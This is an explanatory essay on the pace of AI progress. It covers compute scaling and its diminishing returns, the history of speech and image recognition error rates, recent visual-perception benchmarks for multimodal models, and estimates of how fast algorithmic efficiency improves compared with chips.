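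Diminishing returns don't always produce a straight line over time, either. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

*Y* = *AK*<sup>0.2</sup>*L*<sup>0.8</sup>

where *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is productivity. They took the 0.2 from economic data on research organisations, which spend about 80 percent of the value they add on staff. If *K* doubles every two years and nothing else changes, *Y* doubles every ten. The returns are poor, but output still grows exponentially, at a fifth of the rate of computing.

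The number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, but these counts measure research activity, and a field can publish twice as many papers without building systems that are twice as capable. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of progress on nearly 9,000 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every two and a half to three years, much closer to the pace of chips. The index also rises when researchers introduce new tests, so it isn't a pure measure of capability either. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI's share of computing investment has grown, which would explain some of the faster progress.

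### If spending stops growing

Under logarithmic returns, the pace of progress depends on how fast resources grow. If spending stopped growing, even at a very high level, AI would keep improving, but only as fast as better chips and algorithms allowed.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, spending grows 2.5-fold, and computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold. Together, these increase effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) about 11-fold a year. This table shows the effect of removing one source of growth at a time. The last two columns apply the exponents from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas.

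| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Tenfold steps per year | Years to halve the reducible error at 0.05 | Years to halve it at 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 11.25× | 1.05 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5× | 0.65 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Chips only | 1.5× | 0.18 | 34 | 11 |

If spending stopped growing, progress would continue at about 62 percent of its former pace, or 17 percent if algorithms also stopped improving.

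The middle row may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. If growth in training compute fell from 5-fold a year to the 1.5-fold that chips alone provide, the horizon would grow at a quarter of its former rate, and its long-run doubling time would rise from about six and a half months to just over two years.

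There are physical reasons to expect spending to grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each higher level of investment takes longer to turn into working computers:

- A company spending less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost immediately.
- Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year.
- A very large data centre with its own power plant costs $10 billion to $30 billion and takes two to three years.
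- At around $300 billion, the company needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would rise from $30 billion to $300 billion in two and a half years, well before a factory ordered at the start of that period could open.

Even if progress at the frontier slowed, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, without any growth in investment, the computing cost of a fixed AI job would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Altman, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), gives a faster rate, saying the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

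### Ord's forecast and the new uses of compute

Ord expects scaling to become much less effective soon. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his work, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with perhaps a little in 2026. He thinks adding more chips has been the main driver of AI progress since 2020, and that it will become about half as important. Developers are running out of high-quality text for pretraining, and he expects the other ways of using more compute to run into problems soon afterwards.

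The usual reply to Ord is that developers can also put compute into reinforcement learning, or into inference so that the model works longer on each problem. The first models developed this way made large gains on mathematics and coding without much more pretraining. These methods may also explain why mathematics didn't follow the stable pattern that Zhang and colleagues found on most other tests.

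Ord accepts that there was more to gain. In early 2026 he thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. But the second increase would cost far more than the first. If a company spends 100 on pretraining and 10 on reinforcement learning, the first increase raises its total from 110 to 200, and the second raises it to 1,100. A new use of compute is cheap to scale only while it is a small part of the budget. With inference, the company also pays again every time somebody uses the model.

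High inference costs may be worth paying when a problem has a threshold, so that many cheaper, slightly wrong answers can't replace one correct answer. A reply to Ord, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, though the writer isn't sure that the world works this way. Genewein and colleagues now provide some evidence that it does. They list recent AI results that were possible only with expensive computation, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

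Ord also allows that new methods may keep arriving as old ones reach their limits, so that the long-run trend is a series of S-curves, much as Kurzweil described for computing. This makes his forecast difficult to test. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ben West asked whether steady progress through 2026 would show that a new S-curve had begun. Ord answered that the current methods still had room to grow, so steady progress in 2026 would be only weak evidence against his view. According to METR, Anthropic's models improved faster in the year to October 2026 than they had before. That is evidence against even a slight slowdown in 2026, at least at one company, but Ord's main prediction is about 2027 and later.

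### Small falls in error, large gains in use

The main objection to the linear view is that small falls in error can produce large practical gains. At Kaplan's exponent, 70 times more compute lowers the loss by only 19 percent. A gap of roughly that size separates GPT-2 from GPT-3 and GPT-3 from GPT-4, and each time people could do things with the new model that they couldn't do with the old one. Ord's million-fold example also looks different when the loss is converted to a probability. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

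Altman makes the economic version of this argument in *Three Observations*. He claims, without measuring it, that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Ord concedes in his Forethought essay that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures do, and that profits could then pay for the next round of scaling.

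But Ord is sceptical of the evidence offered so far. West pointed to OpenAI figures in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, which could mean that compute produces revenue in direct proportion. Ord replied that this would be a remarkable coincidence, given how many other things affect revenue. He thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI afford more compute, and doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. He is probably right that similar growth rates can't establish whether compute drives revenue or the reverse. Still, the revenue figures show that OpenAI's customers were willing to pay exponentially more in total for models whose prediction error was falling slowly.

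Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, "or anything in-between". They lean towards faster-than-linear growth for the recent past, because scores on many benchmarks had been rising faster than linearly. If AI takes over more of AI research, they think growth could even be faster than exponential for a while, before bottlenecks slow it and it follows an S-curve. Without that feedback, they conservatively estimate that effective compute would grow tenfold a year. Over a decade, this would produce ten equal steps of progress if returns are logarithmic, or a ten-billion-fold increase if capability grows in proportion to effective compute.

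## Whether machine perception has lagged

Machine perception has a longer record of measurements than language models do. NIST, the American standards agency, tested speech recognition systems throughout the 1990s, and a yearly image recognition competition began in 2010. These records make it possible to test the critics' claim that machines hardly got better at seeing and hearing while chips got exponentially faster.

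The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a machine transcript divided by the number of words spoken. At a rate of 20 percent, the machine makes one mistake for every five words spoken. Popular accounts often report this as 80 percent accuracy.

### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

In *Rest in Peas* (2010), the best-known case for a standstill, the writer Robert Fortner argued that speech recognition had died unnoticed. His main evidence was NIST's chart of results on conversational speech. By his account, the share of words that machines got wrong fell from about 90 percent in 1993 to less than 50 percent in 1995, but stopped falling in 2001 at 20 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change. People get as few as 2 percent of words wrong, a tenth of the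 machines' error rate.

Meanwhile, the available data and computing power kept growing. Researchers in the 1980s had about a million words of digital text, and in 2006 Google published a collection of a trillion. At the long-run rate, a dollar bought about seven and a half times as much computing in 2006 as in 2001. Fortner concluded that adding data or computing power no longer made any difference.

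Fortner attributed this to the way speech recognisers choose the most probable wording. They choose "serve as the inspiration" over the similar-sounding "serve as the installation" because it is ten times as common. But the words that carry most of a sentence's meaning are often rare, and recognisers tend to replace them with common ones. Fortner thought a recogniser would have to understand language to avoid this, so speech recognition, once proposed as a route to artificial intelligence, would first require artificial intelligence. He noted that NIST had stopped testing conversational speech after 2002 and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its funding elsewhere.

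The software developer Jeff Atwood agreed with him in *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, but the post contains a counterexample. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem he had written to his computer, which transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven". The transcript has about 16 mistakes in 63 words (25 percent). In 2008 Bliss spent five minutes training the software to his voice and read the poem again. This time it got two words wrong (3 percent). One poem is weak evidence, but dictation software had evidently improved.

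### The objections in 2010

People who worked on speech recognition replied that an accuracy figure means nothing unless the task is specified. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the Dragon dictation software, made this point in a comment that kmaclean (2010) copied to the VoxForge forum. Dragon worked with one speaker, who knew a machine was listening and talked into a close microphone. Transcribing a conversation between several people is a harder task, and Foley said Dragon didn't claim to do it.

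Roberto Pieraccini, an executive at the speech company SpeechCycle, agreed in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He put accuracy in the high 90s for narrow tasks, such as making a train reservation by phone. An older example supports their view. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* (2026), a Bell Labs machine called Audrey recognised 97 to 99 percent of spoken digits in 1952 from a known speaker who paused between words. Measured by accuracy alone, Audrey was better than the best conversational systems of 2001.

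These replies defend the technology's usefulness more than they answer Fortner, who had himself said that limited vocabularies worked well. Mark Bahner, a reader of the economics blog Econlib, raised a more damaging objection (2010). He pointed out that the curve in Fortner's chart came from a test called Switchboard, which ended in 2002, so it can hardly show a decade of stagnation. Fortner had also left out another conversational curve on NIST's chart, which ran to 2004 and was still improving. IBM reported an error rate of about 15 percent on Switchboard conversations by 2004, which supports Bahner.

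Fortner also claimed that the core method dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Foley disagreed because Dragon relied on hidden Markov models, which treat the words as a hidden cause of the sounds. He compared this to working out what is happening in a baseball game by listening to the crowd from outside the stadium. But speech researchers had used these models for decades by 2010, so Fortner was right that the method was old.

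Pieraccini ended with a prediction that some clever young researcher would find "a smarter recipe". He didn't have to wait long.

### What neural networks changed

Before 2011 a typical recogniser worked roughly like this:

1. It cut the recording into short slices, about a hundred per second.
2. For each slice, it estimated how well the sound matched each of thousands of possible speech sounds.
3. A hidden Markov model, which stored the probability of one sound following another, joined the slices into possible words.
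4. A table of common word sequences ranked the possible sentences, and the program put out the most probable one.

In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a neural network with many layers for the second step and left the rest unchanged. On one set of phone conversations, the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. (The starting rate was worse than the 2001 record because they used a simpler system that went through each recording only once.) Sarah Constantin's survey of benchmark results, *performance trends in ai* (2017), describes this as a break in the trend. Later systems used neural networks for the other steps as well.

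These are some of the best results on conversational speech. The tests before 2004 weren't all the same, so the early rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

| Year | Reported by | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Fortner, from NIST's tests | About 90% |
| 1995 | Fortner, from NIST's tests | Under 50% |
| 2001 | Fortner, from NIST's tests | About 20% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
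| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.3% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

Fortner was therefore wrong that the approach had reached a dead end. The new systems still choose the most probable wording, and they improved without the research into human cognition that he thought was necessary. But he was right that the older methods were producing very little improvement by the mid-2000s, and faster computers alone didn't change that.

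The history of speech recognition fits poorly with Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Speech researchers got faster hardware throughout the 2000s, but their systems improved little until the method changed. The new method also needed the hardware. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the 1980s, but training a deep one on hundreds of hours of recordings became practical only with GPUs.

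From 2001 to 2017 the error rate fell from about 20 percent to 5.1, halving roughly every eight years. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about 650-fold in the same period. Perception therefore improved more slowly than hardware on this test, as the critics say, but any who claim it didn't improve are wrong.

### What "human parity" left out

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had reached human parity, because professional transcribers also got 5.9 percent of the words wrong on the same Switchboard recordings. If people get 5.9 percent of these words wrong, instead of 2 percent as Fortner assumed, machines in 2001 were between three and four times as error-prone as people, not ten. The human error rate also varied between tests. IBM's transcribers got 5.1 percent wrong a few months later, and Microsoft's system matched that rate in August 2017.

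In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), the speech researcher Awni Hannun called the recent progress astounding but thought the claims of human-level performance were much too broad. The test behind those claims consists of 40 phone conversations from 2000 between native English speakers, most of them American, with little background noise. Each speaker has a separate microphone, so no recording contains two voices.

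Hannun listed what such a test can't measure:

- **Accents.** A good recogniser for American English needed over 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and nobody can collect that much for every accent and dialect.
- **Noise.** In a moving car, the noise can be about three times as powerful as the speech. People cope with this fairly well, but the accuracy of recognisers fell much faster as noise increased.
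- **Meaning.** Hearing "let's meet up today" instead of "let's meet up Tuesday" counts as one wrong word, the same as dropping the harmless "up". In Hannun's experience, human transcribers made fewer mistakes that changed the meaning.
- **Context.** People in a real conversation know the topic and can see the speaker's face. Transcribers of isolated recordings don't have this help, which is partly why the human error rate on Switchboard is so high.
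- **Speed and cost.** The most accurate systems had to wait until the speaker had finished, and often used too much computing power for a commercial product.

Newer systems have made progress on some of these problems, but they still make many more errors on meetings and noisy recordings than on clear speech. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, one of the most accurate open models of mid-2025, had an error rate of about 1.6 percent on clearly read audiobooks and 10 percent on recordings of meetings. When Nvidia added noise as powerful as the speech to the audiobooks, the error rate rose to about 10 percent. With noise three times as powerful as the speech, as in Hannun's car, it was about 30 percent.

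Evidence on accents and dialects is older. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech recognisers from five large technology companies on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 19 percent for white speakers and 35 percent for Black speakers. The gap may have narrowed since then, but it shows that a system near "parity" on one test could do badly on ordinary speech from people whose voices were scarce in its training data.

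### Images: a steady fall in error

The standard test for image recognition was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly competition, from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photos into 1,000 categories. The usual score was top-5 accuracy. It counts an answer as correct if any of the program's five best guesses matches the label (AI Index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, 2019).

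The second column below lists the winners' error rates. The halvings column shows how many times the error would have to halve from 100 percent to reach that year's level.

| Year | Top-5 error | Gain in accuracy (points) | Halvings of error | Gain in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 1.83 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.6 | 3.10 | 0.39 |
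| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 3.90 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 4.81 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 5.06 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 5.47 | 0.41 |

The 2012 winner was a deep neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, and its gain of 10.5 points led most of the field to switch to deep networks. Progress measured in points then slowed almost to nothing. Constantin first used this measure and wrote that image recognition was levelling off.

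She then added a correction at the top of her post. Accuracy can't go above 100 percent, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as a program approaches that limit, however good the research is. She proposed plotting the negative logarithm of the error rate instead, as the column of halvings does. On that scale, she found that ImageNet performance rose roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. She then checked six image benchmarks and found that some of the lines were clearly straight, and that it was doubtful whether progress was continuing on only one.

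A straight line on this scale means that error is falling exponentially. If *E* is the error rate, *E*<sub>0</sub> its starting value and *H* the time it takes to halve, then

*E* = *E*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*H*</sup>, so −log<sub>2</sub> *E* = −log<sub>2</sub> *E*<sub>0</sub> + *t*/*H*

The right-hand side rises by 1/*H* every year. The 2010 ImageNet winner made a mistake about once every 3.5 images and the 2017 winner about once every 44, so the number of images per mistake doubled about every 1.9 years, which is the value of *H*. Computing per dollar doubles about as fast, every 1.7 years.

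Measured in halvings, 2012 also looks less exceptional. The neural network's gain of 0.75 halvings was far above the previous year's 0.13, but the gains in 2014 and 2015 were larger still. Neural networks seem to have started a period of faster progress rather than produced a one-time jump. Only one yearly gain was recorded before 2012, so we can't say much about how fast the older methods were improving.

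A scaling law also predicts that error will fall exponentially when compute grows exponentially. If compute doubles every *T* years while error halves every *H* years, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −*T*/*H*, which is the same kind of formula as the one for the reducible error of language models. Constantin's result is therefore consistent with both the view that capability grows exponentially and the view that exponential inputs produce linear gains, depending on whether capability is measured by images per mistake or by the number of times error has halved.

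Each halving of the error rate corrects fewer images than the one before. Going from 28 percent to 14 corrects 14 images in every hundred, while going from 2.3 percent to 1.1 corrects about one. The later halvings hardly matter for sorting holiday photos, but a job that can tolerate only one mistake in 10,000 images would need nearly eight more halvings after the 2017 winner, which would take 15 years at the same rate.

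### Near the ceiling

No error rate can keep halving on a fixed test, because some labels are wrong and some photos show several things but have only one label. Constantin gives an early example, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The best error rate was 0.7 to 0.8 percent in 1998 and 0.4 percent five years later, but the next halving took at least another decade. Progress flattened only because almost no errors were left to fix. The last recorded improvement, from 0.23 to 0.21 percent, meant classifying two more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

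On ImageNet, the best models reached about 91 percent accuracy by 2022 under a stricter rule that allows one guess per photo, and researchers largely stopped competing to raise the score further.

News reports often said that machines had passed human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015. AI Index warns that the human score, a top-5 error of 5.1 percent, comes from one person who labelled images. That person had to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't do. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) says only that computer vision had started to reach human levels on "some restricted visual tasks".

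By 2017, perception looked like deep learning's great success. Constantin found clear jumps in image and speech recognition but none in language tasks, and speculated that neural networks might be better suited to sensory data than to symbols. Language models have since reversed this pattern, and the weakness researchers now study is in visual perception.

### Tests a small child can pass

A program can name the main object in a photo without being able to count objects, tell which one is in front or follow a line. Papert's 1966 project was meant to describe a whole scene. Recent tests of multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, come closer to that aim than ImageNet did.

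Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 questions that need as little language or general knowledge as possible. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. The questions cover 22 kinds of task, such as finding the odd one out or following a tangled line to its end. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 and got 94.1 percent right. The best of the 11 main models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent.

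| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Count identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Find two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow lines to match their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Choose the correct view of a 3D object | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
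| All 22 kinds of task | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The models did best on tasks where a rule determines the answer, such as logical patterns, and worst on tasks that require keeping track of a shape or a line.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. This comparison got a lot of attention, but it is the least reliable part of the work because each group had only 20 children, all from one school, and a 20-point gap on a 20-question test is only four questions.

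Chen and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they turn a picture into words and then reason about the words. In one example, where a person would just follow the line, Gemini described it curving down and along the bottom of the picture, took the wrong branch at a crossing and ended at the wrong rubbish bin. The explanation is plausible, but another of their experiments gives it little support. They asked three image generators to draw the solutions instead of describing them, and none solved any of the mazes. The best generator scored 18.3 percent on a set of 280 adapted questions.

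Bigger models weren't much better. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, a version with 4 billion weights scored 14.6 percent and one with 235 billion scored 22.2 percent, while one with 8 billion did worse than the smallest. This suggests that developers couldn't count on size alone to fix the problem.

A test of clock reading gave a similar result. In September 2025, Alek Safar's ClockBench tested people and 11 leading models on reading drawings of analogue clocks. People got 89 percent right, and the best model got 13 percent.

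### The same test six months later

By July 2026 the BabyVision scores were very different. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its new model, lists five leading models' scores on visual and text tests. GPQA Diamond, in the second column, is a set of difficult science questions on which experts with doctorates in the subject score about 70 percent.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (text) | BabyVision with Python | PerceptionBench | ZeroBench | ZeroBench with Python |
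|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 90.5 | 57.2 | 23 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1 | 88.9 | 59.7 | 17 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 23 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 22 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0 | 81.2 | 47.2 | 17 | 34 |

"With Python" means the model could write and run small programs while it worked, such as ones to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues tested models without such programs, so we can't treat the rise from 49.7 to 90.5 percent as six months of progress in visual perception.

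ZeroBench is a set of 100 visual questions written in early 2025 and meant to be impossible for the models of the time. Moonshot AI gave each of five models five attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The average score was about 20 percent without Python and 39 percent with it. This is good evidence for Marcus's argument that symbolic tools explain much of AI's recent progress.

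A user who needs to count the parts in a photo may not care whether the model examined the image directly or used a program it wrote. The difference matters more for robots and computer use, where the view keeps changing and there may be no time to write a program for each new image.

Comparing the scores of models from the same company is a fairer check on progress, because those models had the same tools. GPT-5.5 answered 16.4 percent of BabyVision questions wrongly, and GPT-5.6 Sol cut that by a third, to 11.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 made half as many errors on the test as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also beat those earlier-named models on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual perception. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on ZeroBench without Python.

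Scores from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, are a reason not to call the problem solved. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), with results updated in November, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6 on counting and Kimi K3 46.0, although Kimi K3 had scored 85.7 on BabyVision. One likely reason for Kimi K3's lower score here is that it did less reasoning. Roboflow's tests cost an average of $0.0052 per image with Kimi K3, which at the model's launch price buys fewer than 350 tokens of output, too few for a long session with image-processing programs.

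### Does seeing trail reasoning?

Comparing raw percentages across tests can't show whether machine perception has lagged, because the tests differ in difficulty. The same models score between 41 and 53 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Those scores are lower than most of their PerceptionBench scores, but this doesn't mean the models see better than they reason.

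Comparing the models with people works better. All five models beat the experts by more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond, which tests written science. On BabyVision, which has tasks that young children can attempt, they still score 4 to 13 points below ordinary adults, even with Python. METR's time horizons were also far shorter for visual computer use than for software.

The gap seems to be closing on BabyVision, where the best score is now within 4 points of the adults' score. But developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles once the test became well known, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples to study the effect of such practice. Moonshot AI gives no human scores for PerceptionBench or ZeroBench, so those two tests can't be used to measure the gap.

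### Flat, sudden or steady?

The only long stretch of nearly flat progress in the record was in conversational speech recognition, from the early or middle 2000s until a change of method in 2011. Image recognition also sped up when researchers changed methods, but it then improved steadily for several years, with error falling by roughly the same factor every couple of years. Measuring accuracy in percentage points hides most of this steady improvement, because it shows a jump in 2012 and then a slowdown.

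Whether perception lagged behind computing depends on the task. Measured by error rates, image recognition improved at close to the pace of computing per dollar, while speech recognition took about eight years to halve its error rate on conversational speech. Counting, tracing and spatial relations have no comparable long series, and the first good scores are recent. These scores show that models are weaker at these tasks than at handling text, but have improved rapidly since January 2026, at least when they can use programs to help them examine images.

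## How fast algorithms improve compared with chips

In the ImageNet competition, the number of images classified per mistake doubled about as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys. Later winners often had more computing power as well as better methods, so this rate doesn't show how fast the algorithms alone improved.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute is needed to reach it. If a network needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain accuracy, and two years later somebody reaches the same accuracy with 50, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Faster chips can't produce this result, because compute is measured in operations, and a given calculation takes the same number of operations on a fast chip as on a slow one.

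OpenAI published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2020. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They trained these networks mostly from open-source code. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

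Over the same period, Moore's law, which they took to mean a doubling every two years, would have made a fixed calculation 11 times cheaper. That is about 3.5 doublings for chips, compared with 5.5 for algorithms. The two gains multiply, so the cost of training a network as good as AlexNet would have fallen about 480-fold. Even at the faster long-run rate of 1.5-fold a year, computing per dollar would have grown 17-fold in seven years, much less than the 44-fold gain from algorithms.

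Hernandez and Brown found faster progress on other tasks, though over shorter periods:

| Level of performance to match | Reduction in compute | Time taken | Compute halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months |
| An earlier English–French translation system | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five at the video game Dota 2 | 5× | 3 months | 1.3 months |

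The shortest periods are a poor guide to the long-run rate. At the Dota 2 rate, compute requirements would fall 625-fold in a year. The first system to do something new often uses more compute than it needs, so its developers can soon make large reductions that they can't repeat every few months.

The method also measures only the savings made after somebody first reaches the chosen level, so AlexNet's own advance over older methods contributes nothing to the factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown point out that a breakthrough may reduce the resources needed from an infeasible amount to a merely high one, and they think such advances are a larger part of progress than the savings that follow. Their figures also exclude the experiments that led to each network, and cover only a few tasks that had attracted heavy investment.

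Older comparisons were less favourable to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that, for problems such as chess, factoring large numbers and simulating physics, the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from better hardware.

### Later estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several newer estimates. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition, and Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Another estimate uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to work out how much less compute it takes to run a model with a given score on GPQA Diamond. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks.

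| Performance held fixed | Period | Compute halves every | Efficiency gain per year (range) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× | OpenAI |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | About a decade from 2012 | 9 months | 2.5× (1.4–8) | Tadepalli |
| Prediction error of language models | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 2.7× (1.8–6.4) | Tadepalli |
| GPQA Diamond score, compute to run the model | 2024–2025 | 7 months | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | Tadepalli |
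| Combined score, most capable models | To 2025 | 4.6 months | 6× (1–50) | Ho and colleagues |
| Combined score, most efficient models | To 2025 | 3.8 months | 9× (3–40) | Ho and colleagues |
| For comparison: computing per dollar | Six decades | 20 months | 1.5× | Genewein and colleagues |

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is estimated to halve every 4 to 25 months on ImageNet and every 4.5 to 14.3 months for language models. Every central estimate has algorithms improving faster than chips, but the ranges are very wide, and two of them include rates below 1.5-fold a year.

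The calculation behind the 6-fold estimate shows why it is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues assume that

*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *S* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Newer models usually have better algorithms and more compute, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. To find *k*, they therefore compare models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share the same algorithms and data. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6 times as much.

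Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated efficiency gain. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

These estimates of "algorithmic" progress also measure more than better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually count any improvement compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, much as economists attribute growth that labor and capital don't explain to productivity. This includes gains from better training data. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

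### Catching up and moving ahead

The fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match a level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress means exceeding the highest level reached so far. A developer can be very good at reproducing last year's best model with less compute and still need much more compute to beat it.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and features specific to that model.

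They measured catch-up progress by finding the smallest training run that scored 15 percent, after adjusting for lucky guesses. A model had passed that level by January 2023. Over the next two years and two months, to the end of the data, the compute required fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

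By contrast, Mertens and colleagues estimate from all the models that shared progress was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.4-fold a year, close to most of the estimates in the table.

Catch-up progress can be so much faster for several reasons:

- **Small models can learn from big ones.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model's training run is cheap, but it relies on compute that somebody spent earlier. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their estimates because of this hidden cost.
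- **The cheapest model is an outlier.** Even after allowing for the developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. As more developers release models, the most extreme result is likely to become more extreme even if the typical model doesn't improve.
- **Developers know what to aim for.** They can tune a small model for a familiar test, which may help more on that test than on anything else.

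Measuring algorithmic progress by falling prices overstates it even more. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies chose to charge.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the top-scoring models from the earliest and latest parts of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two, compared with a factor of 7.5 for shared algorithmic progress.

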